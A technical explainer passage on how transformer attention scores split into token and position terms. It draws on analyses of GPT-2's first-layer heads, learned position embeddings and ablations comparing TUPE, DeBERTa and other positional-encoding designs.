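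On its slope, the wave changes much faster. Choose the rotation so that the peak lies 256 positions ahead of the query, where the causal mask hides it. The score is then

A cos(ω(i − j + 256)) = −A sin(ω(i − j))

which near the query falls by about Aω with each step back. A fall of 3 per step needs a weight of about 490, less than a three-hundredth of what the peak needs.

| Waves in use | What singles out the position | Weight for a margin of 3 |
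|---|---|---|
| One, period 4 | peak | 3 |
| One, period 1,024 | peak | about 160,000 |
| One, period 1,024 | slope | about 490 |
| 32, periods of about 6 to 13 | peak | about 0.4 each |

The last row uses the sinusoids of the original transformer in 768 dimensions, which gives 384 waves with periods from about 6 positions to about 60,000. Each wave takes up two of a head's 64 query dimensions, so a head can use at most 32 waves. If it uses the 32 fastest, their margins add up and each needs only a small weight. A model with these embeddings could therefore have a sharp previous-token head without large weights.

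The slope has two drawbacks. A sine of period 1,024 stops falling 256 positions back, and keys more than 512 positions back would score higher than the current token. To cover GPT-2's full context, the period has to be about 2,048 and the sine's weight about 980. The slope also gives the highest score to the latest position the mask allows, which is the query's own. With a fall of 3 per step, the current token gets an attention weight of 0.95 and the previous one gets 0.05.

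Under a stricter mask, the latest allowed position would be the previous one. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) assumes such a mask when it constructs a three-layer induction circuit without positional encoding. The first layer uses a marker at the start of the text to reconstruct the position, and the second layer attends to the previous token.

In GPT-2, the slope alone doesn't move the head's attention off the present token, but adding a weak, fast wave is enough to do so. For example, if the score falls by 1 per step and we add a wave of period 4 and amplitude 4, rotated to peak at distance 1, the total scores for distances 0 to 5 are 0, 3, −2, −7, −4 and −1. The previous position gets an attention weight of about 0.93, because the wave separates it from its neighbours and the slope suppresses the wave's later peaks at distances 5, 9 and beyond.

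The margin needed to focus on one key also grows with the logarithm of the number of keys. In the ideal outer-product table, all keys but one score 0. At position 1,000, a margin of 3 over the other 999 keys gives the target only 2 percent of the attention, and reaching 90 percent requires a margin of about 9.1. Huang and colleagues account for this in their theoretical model by multiplying every score by the logarithm of the input length, which standard transformers don't do.

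### What trained position embeddings look like

GPT-2 learns its position embeddings, so they need not be waves. But if the dot product of any two position embeddings depends only on the distance between them, they must be waves in some set of coordinates. The list p_1, p_2, … then has the same dot products as the list p_2, p_3, …, and two lists with the same dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. One matrix U therefore takes every position embedding to the next. U rotates separate planes and leaves any remaining directions unchanged or flips them, so each embedding is a set of waves sampled at that position. U also serves as the W_QK of a previous-token head, since p_i^T U p_j is largest when j = i − 1.

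Wennberg and Henter looked for this property in BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT, text-encoding models from 2018 to 2020 that learn their position embeddings and attend in both directions. The dot products came closer to a Toeplitz matrix in the newer and better models. The fit also improved from ALBERT's first version to its second, which trained for longer.

A distance-based pattern doesn't automatically extend to positions that were rare in a model's training. BERT was trained on sequences of 128 tokens for the first nine tenths of its training and 512 tokens for the last tenth. Its Toeplitz pattern is much clearer in the first 128 positions. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, the embeddings from position 385 onwards look almost untrained.

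Dot products between embeddings leave out W_QK, so Wennberg and Henter also computed the scores of the 12 first-layer heads in ALBERT's base model. They replaced every token embedding with the average over the vocabulary, which keeps the position–position term and the average of the mixed terms. The resulting score tables were also close to Toeplitz. Some heads' scores peaked at short distances, such as the previous or next token, and others depended little on position.

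They then replaced the position embeddings with a score that depends only on distance, a sum of five bell-shaped curves for each head. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 78.8 without any position information, 81.6 with the curves and 83.8 with its original embeddings, so distance alone recovered a little over half of the lost points. The comparison somewhat favors the original embeddings, because ALBERT used ordinary position embeddings in its main training and adapted to the curves only on each task's own data.

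The tests by Huang and colleagues are newer and cover models with a causal mask. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks, starting each example at a random position, and examined the position–position tables of five that handled longer inputs well. They fixed LayerNorm's divisor at an average value. Most heads had an offset variance near zero, but one, in a model trained to copy strings with no repeated tokens, had a variance of 8.4. Its scores are high at short and very long distances, and uneven along the diagonals. But when they applied the softmax to windows of 50 positions from different parts of the table, the previous position received a weight of about 0.8 in every window.

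They also varied how far back the model has to look. In three tasks, it must output every token, every second token or every third token of its input, which it can do by attending one, two or three positions back. Two-layer models with learned position embeddings, trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, were at least 97 percent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens in all three tasks. Models without position embeddings reached 4 percent in the first task and zero in the other two, even though the design search allowed them up to five layers. Learned embeddings handle an offset of 3 as well as an offset of 1, as the rotation argument would suggest, at least when training covers all the positions.

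GPT-2 small's position embeddings are only partly wave-like. About 60 of the 768 coordinates carry nearly all the variation. Plotted against position, some are close to straight lines, and others are rounded zigzags that repeat about every 512 positions, with their peaks spread evenly over the cycle. The first ten or so positions don't fit these patterns. A wave of period 512 has too flat a peak to single out one position, since a margin of 3 over the adjacent positions would need a weight of about 40,000. The straight lines never reverse direction, so they suit a head that favours recent positions.

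This fits what Huang and colleagues found when they repeated their test on GPT-2 small. Many heads had nearly uniform position–position tables. Others, with offset variances between 66 and 142, had high scores at short distances and again at about 300, which a single wave of period 512 doesn't explain. The head with the highest variance, a first-layer head, still favoured nearby keys in 128-position windows from different parts of the context, except at the very beginning. Its attention covered several short distances rather than just one.

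Huang and colleagues conjecture that training favours distance-based scores when the task is the same at every position, as grammar mostly is away from the start of a document. Their tables leave out the query bias, which also removes the key-only position term. A GPT-2 head with a uniform position–position table may therefore still attend more to recent tokens, if its query bias aligns with the straight-line coordinates of the keys.

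## Which terms dominate which heads in the first layer of GPT-2?

Kamoda and colleagues computed the six terms for the 12 first-layer heads of GPT-2 small, numbered 0 to 11, and found that the query bias does make some of these heads favour recent tokens. Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from that layer of a single small model from 2019. It shows what trained heads can do with the six terms, but other models may use them differently.

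Kamoda and colleagues analyzed only the model's weights, without running it on text. LayerNorm's divisor also depends on the token, so they drew three curves for the position–position term, one each for the average, largest and smallest divisor across the vocabulary at each position.

### The position terms

In heads 1 and 7, which Kamoda and colleagues examine most closely, the key-only position term rises almost linearly with the key's position. The nearest visible keys therefore score highest for almost any query, much as they do with ALiBi's distance penalty, although nobody designed GPT-2 to work this way.

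The position–position term rises and falls in waves. For a query at position 500, it also gives nearby keys high scores, but it has more humps at longer distances. Adding the straight line lowers those distant humps relative to the near one. After dividing by 8 and applying the softmax, nearly all the weight falls on the closest tokens and the waves almost disappear. The same combination of a slope and a wave can produce a previous-token head, but this wave is too slow to single out one position.

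### The token terms

To examine the token–token term, Kamoda and colleagues took the second piece of a split word or name as the query and ranked all 50,257 tokens by score. For "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" first and "Al" second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". It ranks "Albert" first for "Einstein", and its top four tokens for "Korea" are "North" and "South", each with and without a leading space. Head 7 looks well suited to detokenization, which means joining the pieces of a word or name. Heads 3 and 4 also rank "Tok" highly for "yo", and head 4 ranks "Liber" first for "tarian".

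They then compared the scores with how often pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams) occur in OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. For each query token, they used the AUROC to measure how well the token–token scores pick out the tokens that commonly precede it. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Head 7 has the highest average AUROC over all query tokens, 0.88.

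This figure may partly reflect a general preference for common tokens rather than matching between specific pairs. A few common tokens, such as "the", precede many others, so a head that gave common tokens high scores for every query would also do well. Kamoda and colleagues use raw embeddings, so their token–token term includes any such preference, which centring the embeddings first would remove. Frequency does not easily explain examples like "Tok" and "yo", but these were selected, whereas the AUROC covers the whole vocabulary.

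Head 1 has an average AUROC of only 0.40. Kamoda and colleagues plotted its token–token scores for a random sample of tokens and saw a bright diagonal line, because a token tends to give its highest score to another copy of itself. The scores range from −47 to 127, compared with −35 to 31 in head 7. Researchers call such a head a duplicate-token head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists three in GPT-2 small, two of them in the first layer (heads 1 and 5). It also lists ten previous-token heads, none in the first two layers.

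In head 7, the key-only token term falls as the token becomes more common, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the term and frequency in OpenWebText. In head 1 the correlation is −0.31. Head 7's key-only term therefore favours rare tokens whatever the query. Differences in embedding length between rare and common tokens can't explain much of this, since LayerNorm largely removes them. The direction of an embedding must also carry information about the token's frequency, which affects the key-only term through head 7's query bias.

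### Why position predicts head 7's attention but not head 1's

Kamoda and colleagues compared the attention weights predicted from the two position terms with the real weights at position 500, averaged over many texts from OpenWebText. For head 7, the predicted and real weights are similar, with most of the weight on the nearest tokens. But head 1 attends mainly to its own position in real text, far more than predicted.

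They attribute the difference to head 1's token–token term, and the sizes of the scores support this. Head 1's position–position scores span about 40, or 5 after the division by 8, so that term can make the best-placed key's attention weight at most e^5, or about 150, times the worst-placed key's. If a copy of the query token scores 80 higher than an ordinary token, which is well within the range of the token–token scores, that term makes its weight e^10, or about 22,000, times the ordinary token's.

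But size alone doesn't explain why head 7 fits so well, because its token–token scores span 66, a factor of about 3,800 in attention weight between the extremes. In any single text, a well-matched token could easily outweigh a difference in position.

Averaging over texts probably accounts for the rest. The tokens 20 and 40 positions before the query vary from text to text. Once we average over enough texts, head 7's token scores differ little between those distances, and the position terms determine the shape of the curve. Averaging doesn't even out head 1's token scores in the same way, because the key at the query's own position always has the same token as the query. Head 1's strongest token match is therefore at distance zero in every text, so it remains after averaging.

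The close fit for head 7 shows that the position terms describe its average attention, but it is much weaker evidence of how the head divides attention in a particular sentence. The fit may also overstate the effect of position. The pieces of a word are adjacent in real text, so head 7's token–token matches also raise the average weight on the previous position.

### The first position

GPT-2's position embeddings all have about the same variance, except for the first, whose variance is exceptionally high, and the last, whose variance is exceptionally low. The first position's high variance gives it a large LayerNorm divisor, which raises its attention weight because its score before that division is negative. For example, dividing a score of −24 by 3 instead of 1 raises it to −8. Attention then divides scores by 8, so the increase of 16 becomes 2, which multiplies the weight by about 7.

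Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule, since LayerNorm amplifies attention to a key only if that key is at the first position. They suggest the model uses the first position as an attention sink. The effect fades in longer texts because the rising key-only position term lifts nearby keys above the first one. In the heads they show, most of the first key's advantage is gone by position 500.

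The attention sink in GPT-2's later layers also depends on the first position embedding, but through what the first layer's MLP computes from it. In layers 4 to 11, *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured an average attention weight of 0.563 on the first position from queries in the second half of a text. Replacing the first position embedding with the second reduced this to 0.017, while erasing the token embedding at that position left it at 0.561. Swapping the MLP's processed signal between the first two positions reduced the weight to 0.035, but swapping only the raw embeddings at the same point had almost no effect.

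The last position looks undertrained. As a query, it gives every key nearly the same position–position score, unlike the positions just before it. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the model never received a training signal there, because its training text had no 1,025th token to predict.

### Separating position from content in the keys

The six terms are exact, but LayerNorm's divisor ties each position term to the tokens in the text. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, gives up some accuracy for a clean separation. With centred embeddings, and with LayerNorm's scale and shift merged into the weights, the key at position j is

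key_j = √d × W_K (e_j + p_j) / |e_j + p_j|

where d is 768 and the bars stand for the length of a vector. For a query at position i, Gibson replaces this with a sum of two parts:

content part = √d × W_K (e_j + p_i) / |e_j + p_i|

position part = √d × W_K (p_j − p_i) / √(|p_j|² + C²)

The content part is the key the token at j would have at the query's position i. It depends on which token is at j, but not on j itself. The position part accounts for the move from i to j. Its divisor uses a single number C, the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths, so it no longer depends on the token.

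The content part's divisor is more accurate than the position part's. It is nearly exact for a key close to the query, because position embeddings change length only slowly along the text. The position part's divisor relies on token and position embeddings being almost at right angles (their cosine similarity is below 0.15 throughout), and it ignores a variation of about 20 percent either way between tokens. Subtracting p_i reduces the resulting error when the key is near the query, because p_j − p_i is then small. The approximation is therefore most accurate for nearby keys, and most first-layer heads put the majority of their attention on the previous 50 tokens.

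Gibson measured the error as the total variation distance between the real and approximate attention weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. The distance was typically about 0.05, meaning that the approximation puts about 5 percent of the attention on the wrong positions. This figure comes from 100 random texts and six heads with broad attention. Gibson doesn't report a separate figure for heads that attend sharply to their neighbours.

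With the keys split in two, the attention weight becomes a product of a position factor and a content factor, divided by the total over all keys. The position factor is the positional kernel:

kernel at j = softmax over j of (query_i · position part_j / 8)

The query contains a token part, a position part and a bias, so its dot product with the position part of the key combines three of the six terms: token–position, position–position and key-only position. A kernel can therefore change with the query token, but Gibson finds that it changes only a little in GPT-2's first layer. The kernels also keep much the same shape as the query moves along the text.

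There are three types. Local kernels concentrate on the last few tokens, slowly decaying ones spread their weight over a longer stretch, and uniform ones treat all earlier positions about equally. Setting each head's kernel beside its AUROC from Kamoda and colleagues shows how position and token preferences combine:

| Head | AUROC of token–token scores against bigram counts | Positional kernel |
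|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | local |
| 11 | 0.81 | nearly uniform |
| 6 | 0.79 | slowly decaying |
| 0 | 0.73 | slowly decaying |
| 4 | 0.69 | local |
| 3 | 0.63 | local |
| 10 | 0.62 | slowly decaying |
| 2 | 0.55 | slowly decaying |
| 8 | 0.44 | slowly decaying |
| 1 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| 9 | 0.40 | slowly decaying |
| 5 | 0.29 | nearly uniform |

A detokenization head needs both a high AUROC and a local kernel. Only head 7 is near the top on both measures, which makes it the best candidate for joining word pieces. Heads 3 and 4 come next, since they attend locally but have weaker token preferences. Head 11 has the second-highest AUROC, but its kernel is nearly uniform, so an "Albert" 300 tokens back gets almost the same score as the one just before "Einstein".

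The kernels also distinguish the two duplicate-token heads. Every copy of the query token gets the same content factor, so the kernel determines how a head divides its attention among the copies. Head 1 favours nearby copies, while head 5 gives similar weight to copies anywhere in the text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also identified head 5 as a duplicate-token head, using its outputs rather than its attention scores. Nine of the ten learned features the paper examined for that head related to duplicate tokens.

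### What the broad heads are for

Gibson focuses mainly on heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which have slowly decaying kernels and depend only weakly on content. Such heads are hard to describe by listing the tokens they attend to, because they attend a little to almost everything. Gibson shows that together they produce a simple weighted sum over the surrounding text.

Every token in the text affects the softmax denominator, so in general one can't state what a single token contributes without knowing the other tokens. But if the denominator is nearly constant, each token contributes separately.

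A broad kernel keeps the denominator stable for the same reason that a large sample has a stable average. If we treat the earlier tokens as independent draws, the variance of the denominator is proportional to the sum of the squared kernel values. For a kernel spread evenly over 50 keys, that sum is 1/50, so the denominator's standard deviation is about a seventh of a single content factor's. For a kernel spread evenly over two keys, the ratio is about seven tenths.

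In real texts, the denominators of the six heads are fairly stable, though heads 0, 6 and 8 vary more than the others because they are sensitive to stop words such as "the" and "of". Computer code, which contains few stop words, produces outliers in heads 6 and 8.

Gibson then took the denominators from one ordinary "calibration text", treated them as constants, and gave all six heads the same kernel. With these simplifications, Gibson could calculate how much each token in the vocabulary would push each neuron in the first MLP up or down. One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English: "favour", "colour" and "BBC" push it up, and "favor", "color" and "Texas" push it down. This neuron was not active anywhere in the calibration text, so Gibson must have learned what it responds to from the weights.

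For the neurons Gibson selected, the predicted contribution of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution over 1,000 texts, and left 14 percent of the variance in the true contribution unexplained. The test always used "the" as the query token. The method is less reliable for unusual prose. In the Bible, which has an abnormal density of stop words, it consistently underestimated the input to a neuron that responds to religious text.

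### What "dominates" can mean

So far, the evidence for a term's importance has been the range of its scores or the shape of its curve. Kamoda and colleagues also removed one term at a time and measured how much the attention weights changed. If Q stands for the real weights and P for the weights without the term, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D(P‖Q) = sum over j of P_j × log(P_j / Q_j)

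which is zero when the two sets of weights are the same. In heads 1 and 7, the token–token term, the position–position term and the two key-only terms all had relatively large effects. The two mixed terms had smaller ones.

Removal can rank terms quite differently from size or variance. Suppose four terms, already divided by 8, give these scores to three keys:

| Term | Scores at the three keys | Variance across keys | KL divergence when removed |
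|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 20, 20) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−8, 0, 0) | 14.2 | 0.002 |
| C | (−6, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 0.0002 |
| D | (0, 0, 2) | 0.9 | 0.43 |

Term A has the largest scores but no effect on the attention weights, because it is the same for every key. Term B varies most across keys, but removing it barely changes the weights because term C also suppresses the first key. Term D is the smallest, but removing it changes the weights most because it determines which of the two unsuppressed keys gets more weight.

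Removing B and C together gives a divergence of 1.38, several hundred times the sum of their separate effects. This matters for head 7, where the key-only position term and the position–position term both favour nearby tokens. If we remove one, the other still shifts attention towards the query, so testing them separately may understate how much the head depends on position. Gibson's kernel avoids this by treating all the position terms as a single factor.

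The size of the divergence also depends on its direction. D(P‖Q) becomes large when removing a term sends attention to keys that the head normally ignores. With B and C removed, the reverse divergence, D(Q‖P), is only 0.11.

Shifting a vector between the token and position embeddings can affect these results too. If we ignore LayerNorm's divisor, the shift changes the two key-only terms only by a constant, so the effect of removing them stays the same. Kamoda and colleagues' figures for the other four terms apply to GPT-2's embeddings as they are, and could be different if the embeddings were centred.

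*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) tests heads without splitting their scores into terms. It holds the query fixed and rearranges the tokens before it. A head is acting positionally if its attention weights stay in place, and "symbolically" if they move with the tokens. The paper proves that a head can come close to doing both only if its attention is nearly uniform. Gibson's product shows why, since the weights stay in place when all content factors are equal and follow the tokens when the kernel is flat, so every key gets the same weight when both conditions hold. By this test, head 5 should be largely symbolic, while head 7, which relies on both factors, should be neither.

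Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average out position instead. For each pair of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute the average attention from one to the other across a whole corpus. They then rank heads by how far their output departs from what these averages predict. The highest-ranked heads include ones that copy from the context, such as induction heads, but also positional heads. A large departure therefore shows that token identities alone can't account for a head's output, but not whether position or context is responsible.

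None of these measures shows whether a score matters for what the model does with a word. Kamoda and colleagues point out that detokenization also happens in later layers. They add that attention to close tokens should switch off when a word is already whole, which their analysis doesn't explain. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested detokenization directly in twelve models. They took internal vectors from a run where the model had joined a split word and copied them into a run where it had failed. Models with learned position embeddings, like GPT-2, took 5 to 10 layers to join the pieces, and models with rotary encoding took 1 to 5.

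Their closest analysis is of Llama 2-7B, a rotary model, where most of attention's effect comes from a few heads in the second layer. Copying over the vectors these heads read from the first piece of the word helped the model build the word, but copying over the attention weights made almost no difference. If the same is true of GPT-2, much of head 7's effect could come from attending to whatever token comes just before, and its preference for "sap" before "iens" would matter less than its AUROC suggests.

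## Do the mixed token–position terms matter?

In the two first-layer heads of GPT-2 that Kamoda and colleagues tested most closely, removing a mixed term changed the attention weights less than removing any other term. But those heads had been trained with all the terms in place. Designers of other models have trained whole networks with some terms left out or rebuilt, which makes it possible to compare how well the networks perform.

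### What a mixed term can do

The token–position term, e_i^T W_QK p_j, lets the current word change which positions the head favours. The position–token term, p_i^T W_QK e_j, lets the current word's position change which words the head favours. For example, a head could attend to a greeting when the current word is near the start of a letter, but not when it is further on.

A head would be more useful if how far back it attends could also depend on the current word. In English, an adjective usually comes directly before its noun, while a verb's subject may be several words back. A head might therefore benefit from attending one position back from "house" and further back from "were".

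With position embeddings like GPT-2's, the token–position term can hardly do this, because it doesn't contain the query position i. For a given query word, the term changes by the same amount between keys j − 1 and j at every query position. If the preference is to depend only on distance, every step back must therefore change the score by the same amount, so the term must be a straight line in j (ignoring LayerNorm's divisor). The line could be steep for "house" and shallow for "were", so how strongly the head favours recent tokens can depend on the query word. But a straight line can't produce a peak three positions before the query.

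This restriction disappears if the model uses vectors for distances instead of places. With a vector r_(i−j) for the distance between query and key, the token–position term has a separate score for every combination of query word and distance, so the score for "were" can peak three positions back. The position–token term has a separate score for every combination of key word and distance, so a head could attend to "not" only from nearby and to a person's name from anywhere.

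### From places to distances

Shaw and coworkers introduced the first relative scheme for transformers in 2018. As the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes it, the model learns a vector a for each distance, up to a cutoff, and adds it to the key:

score(i, j) = q_i^T k_j + q_i^T a_(j−i)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key. The second part is a relative token–position term, which the survey interprets as the current query's preference for a direction and distance.

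Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, had a practical reason to use distances. Their language model reads text in segments and reuses the hidden states of the previous segment. If those states carried absolute positions, the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth token of the new one would look as if they stood in the same place. *Highway Transformer* (2020) writes out the four terms of their score, which in the notation used here are

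score(i, j) = q_i^T k_j + q_i^T W_R r_(i−j) + u^T k_j + v^T W_R r_(i−j)

W_R is a separate key matrix for distances, r_(i−j) is a sinusoidal vector, and u and v are learned vectors shared by all queries. From left to right, the terms are content matching, content-dependent distance, a global content bias and a global distance bias.

The vectors u and v replace the query's position in the absolute expansion. This makes the old position–token term depend only on the key token. The position–position term becomes a single function of distance, and the only mixed term left is the content-dependent distance term.

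The model beat the best published results on five language-modelling benchmarks. Those results can't isolate what any one term contributed, because the model's reuse of hidden states was also new.

### Two opposite designs from 2020

In June 2020, two Microsoft teams working on text encoders like BERT came to opposite conclusions about the mixed terms. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* proposes TUPE (Transformer with Untied Positional Encoding), which drops both mixed terms and keeps the position–position term. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps both mixed terms and drops the position–position term.

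The case for TUPE began with a plot of the four terms in a trained BERT, where the two mixed terms looked uniform. Ke and colleagues also argue that a word has little to do with its place in the input, especially in BERT, whose training inputs can join sentences from different documents. Their score is

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) + (U_Q p_i)^T (U_K p_j)

Only word embeddings enter the first layer. Position has its own matrices, U_Q and U_K, which all layers share, so the model computes the position scores once and adds them in every layer.

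To find out which change mattered, Ke and colleagues trained intermediate versions and compared their averages on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks:

| Model | How position enters | Mixed terms | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT baseline | added once, at the input | yes | 82.96 |
| Intermediate version | own matrices, every layer | yes | 83.64 |
| TUPE without the change for the first token | own matrices, every layer | no | 83.81 |
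| TUPE | the same, with special scores for the first token | no | 84.47 |

The first token in BERT is a marker whose final vector represents the whole text. TUPE gives this marker constant position scores so that it doesn't favour the opening words.

The two middle models differ only in the mixed terms and a scaling factor. Removing the mixed terms raised the average by 0.17, but changes on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 1.77 on RTE to a gain of 1.50 on STS. RTE has only 276 development examples, so that loss is about five answers. The fine-tuning was repeated with five random seeds, but this doesn't capture chance differences between pre-training runs. The 0.17 gain is best read as no measurable difference, and Ke and colleagues also conclude only that removing the terms does no harm.

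DeBERTa's score has three terms:

score(i, j) = q_i^T k_j + q_i^T κ_(i−j) + ρ_(j−i)^T k_j

Two different matrices produce the vectors κ and ρ from one learned table of distance vectors. He and colleagues motivate the mixed terms with the example of the words "deep" and "learning", which depend on each other much more when adjacent than when in different sentences.

Moving "deep" next to "learning" raises its score by the bonus "learning" would give any word there, plus the bonus "deep" would get at that distance from any query word. No term gives a bonus for this particular pair at this distance, so the mixed terms can't fully capture the example. However, the softmax multiplies the distance factors by the factor for how well the words match, so a well-matched pair gains more weight. In later layers, q and k also carry context.

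He et al. tested each mixed term by pre-training a model without it. The MNLI column below gives accuracy on the test version whose texts resemble the training data. SQuAD 2.0 consists of answerable and unanswerable questions about Wikipedia passages, and RACE is a reading-comprehension test drawn from English exams in China.

| Model | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, base size | 86.3 | 82.5 | 71.7 |
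| without token–position | 85.9 | 81.3 | 69.3 |
| without position–token | 86.0 | 80.8 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, retrained in the same setting | 84.9 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

The losses of 0.3 or 0.4 on MNLI are about as large as the spread between seeds, since five fine-tuning runs of the full model ranged from 86.1 to 86.5. The losses of 2.4 and 2.1 on RACE are harder to attribute to chance.

Removing either mixed term from DeBERTa lowered its RACE score, by 2.2 points for one and 1.8 for the other. These tests left out the step that adds absolute positions just before the output, which could have made up for the missing term.

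### Why the results don't contradict each other

The terms the TUPE team removed link words to absolute positions and can barely express a preference for a distance, while the mixed terms the DeBERTa team removed link words to distances. The TUPE paper makes this point in a footnote about DeBERTa and an earlier model, XLNet, which also benefited from relating words to relative positions.

The position–position terms differ too. With distance vectors, this term is one number per distance, and DeBERTa's mixed terms can supply it. If q̄ is the average query, then

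q_i^T κ_(i−j) = (q_i − q̄)^T κ_(i−j) + q̄^T κ_(i−j)

and the last part depends on distance alone. A DeBERTa head can therefore look one position back from every word without a position–position term. In an absolute model, the same averaging gives a preference for fixed places in the text, so dropping position–position there would remove the usual way to build a previous-token head. TUPE's position scores did learn such patterns: some of its 12 heads favour the previous position and others the next.

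DeBERTa's ablations are fairly good evidence that relative mixed terms matter. When He and colleagues removed one of the two terms, the other could still supply a curve over distance, so the model mainly lost the dependence of that curve on the query's word or on the key's. But they did not train a model with a plain distance curve and neither mixed term, so the ablations don't show what the two terms contribute together.

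A version of TUPE comes close to that missing model. It has no mixed terms but adds one learned score per distance, a scheme from Google's T5 model. The TUPE and DeBERTa teams both pre-trained models the size of BERT-base on Wikipedia and BookCorpus for a million steps with batches of 256, and their baselines scored almost the same on MNLI (84.93 and 84.9). This version of TUPE scored 86.21, and DeBERTa scored 86.3.

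On MNLI, a model without mixed terms did about as well as one with them. The comparison isn't controlled, since the models also differ in vocabulary, masking and treatment of special tokens. Ke and colleagues also didn't test on SQuAD or RACE, where DeBERTa's mixed terms made the most difference. Those tests use whole passages, while MNLI compares two short texts, so word-dependent distance preferences may matter more in longer inputs.

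The papers also seem to disagree about projections. Ke and colleagues credit separate matrices for position with the 0.68-point gain from the first model in their table to the second. He and colleagues found almost no change when they let words and distances share matrices, which removed 14 million parameters. The MNLI score stayed at 86.3, and the SQuAD 2.0 score fell from 82.5 to 82.3.

But the intermediate version in the TUPE paper also differs from BERT by feeding position information to every layer rather than only to the first. DeBERTa does the same, with or without shared matrices. The gain may therefore come from feeding position information to every layer, though neither paper tests this separately.

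### What later designs kept

Absolute mixed terms went out of use with absolute position embeddings. Most recent language models use some form of relative encoding, according to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), a paper on the SwiftKey phone keyboard. To test why, the researchers shifted the position numbers of the input. The keyboard model's hit@3 score, which measures how often the right word is among the top three suggestions, fell from 30.04 to 24.24 with absolute encoding and rose from 29.13 to 30.09 with a relative encoding. Without the shift, the two encodings performed about equally well on contexts of up to 25 words.

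Designs based on distance disagree about whether words should affect the distance preference:

| Design | Position signal | Token–position | Position–token | Position–position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GPT-2 | places | yes | yes | yes |
| Shaw and coworkers | distances | yes | no | no |
| Transformer-XL | distances | yes | became key-only | one curve over distance |
| T5, ALiBi | distances | no | no | one curve over distance |
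| TUPE, basic version | places | no | no | yes |
| DeBERTa | distances | yes | yes | no |

Rotary encoding doesn't fit into the table, because it rotates the query and key and adds no separate position term. But designers have made position depend more on content in rotary encoding too. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two language-model papers from 2025, letting the rotation frequencies vary with the token helped the models handle texts longer than those in training.

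### Distance preferences that depend on content

Parabolic Positional Encoding itself is a scheme for vision models, where small patches of an image take the place of tokens. Its score is

score(i, j) = a_i · Δ² + b_i · Δ + q_i^T k_j, where Δ = W_p (r_j − r_i)

Here r_i is the location of patch i, W_p is a learned matrix, and Δ² is Δ with each entry squared. The model computes a_i and b_i from the content of the query patch and keeps every entry of a_i negative. The first two parts together form a relative token–position term.

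On a line of text, with x = j − i, the position score would be ax² + bx, which peaks at x = −b/(2a). For a token with a = −1, the score would peak one position back if b = −2 and three back if b = −6. The distance would therefore depend on the current token, which isn't possible with an absolute token–position term.

Øhrstrøm and colleagues also ran the comparison that the DeBERTa paper lacks. They replaced a_i and b_i with learned constants for each head, so that the curve over distance stayed but no longer depended on content. They trained small models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels, and tested them at larger sizes too:

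| Model | Accuracy at 224 × 224 | Accuracy at 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 79.2 | 69.8 |
| Same curve for all content | 78.4 | 64.0 |
| No squared-distance part | 77.2 | 30.1 |

The squared-distance part matters most. Letting the curve depend on content adds 0.8 points at the training size and 5.8 at the largest size. Computing a_i and b_i from content also takes extra parameters, but these probably explain little of the gain. When Øhrstrøm and colleagues shrank a larger version of the model to compensate for its additional position parameters, its accuracy was 80.7, compared with 80.6 at full size. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds for text.

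Because the position part stands apart in the formula, they can also score each head as position-led or content-led. Let P_ij be the exponential of the position part, Y_ij the exponential of q_i^T k_j, and γ_i the sum of P_ij Y_ij over all keys. A head's score is

z = average over i and j of (P_ij − Y_ij) / γ_i

The analysis counts only the most-attended keys that together receive 80 percent of a query's attention. A positive z marks a position-led head, and a negative z marks a content-led one. By this measure, most heads are balanced, and the specialised heads of both kinds are concentrated in the first five layers.

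This score doesn't separate position-led heads that make heavy use of the mixed term from those with a fixed preference for some distance, because P_ij depends on the content of the query patch. The score can also change when the attention weights don't. If there are only two keys and their position and content scores are all zero, each key gets half the attention and z is 0. Adding 1 to both content scores leaves the weights at one half but moves z to −0.32, so the head counts as content-led. The scores are useful for picking out heads to examine, but they don't measure how much of the attention is due to position.

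### What a small mixed term shows

If removing a mixed term from a trained head barely changes the attention weights, the head makes little use of that term on the inputs tested. This is unsurprising in GPT-2, because an absolute token–position term can do little more with distance than shift attention towards recent or older tokens. The result is not evidence against giving a new model relative mixed terms, which can do much more with distance.

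In the image models, content-dependent distance added less than one point at the training size and helped mainly on images much larger than any in training. A test on short, ordinary texts could therefore miss a similar effect in a language model.

TUPE's results show that a text encoder can learn to do without absolute mixed terms, but they don't show that BERT's own heads made no use of them. Deleting the terms from a trained BERT might reduce its accuracy, even though a model trained without them could learn other ways to do the same work.

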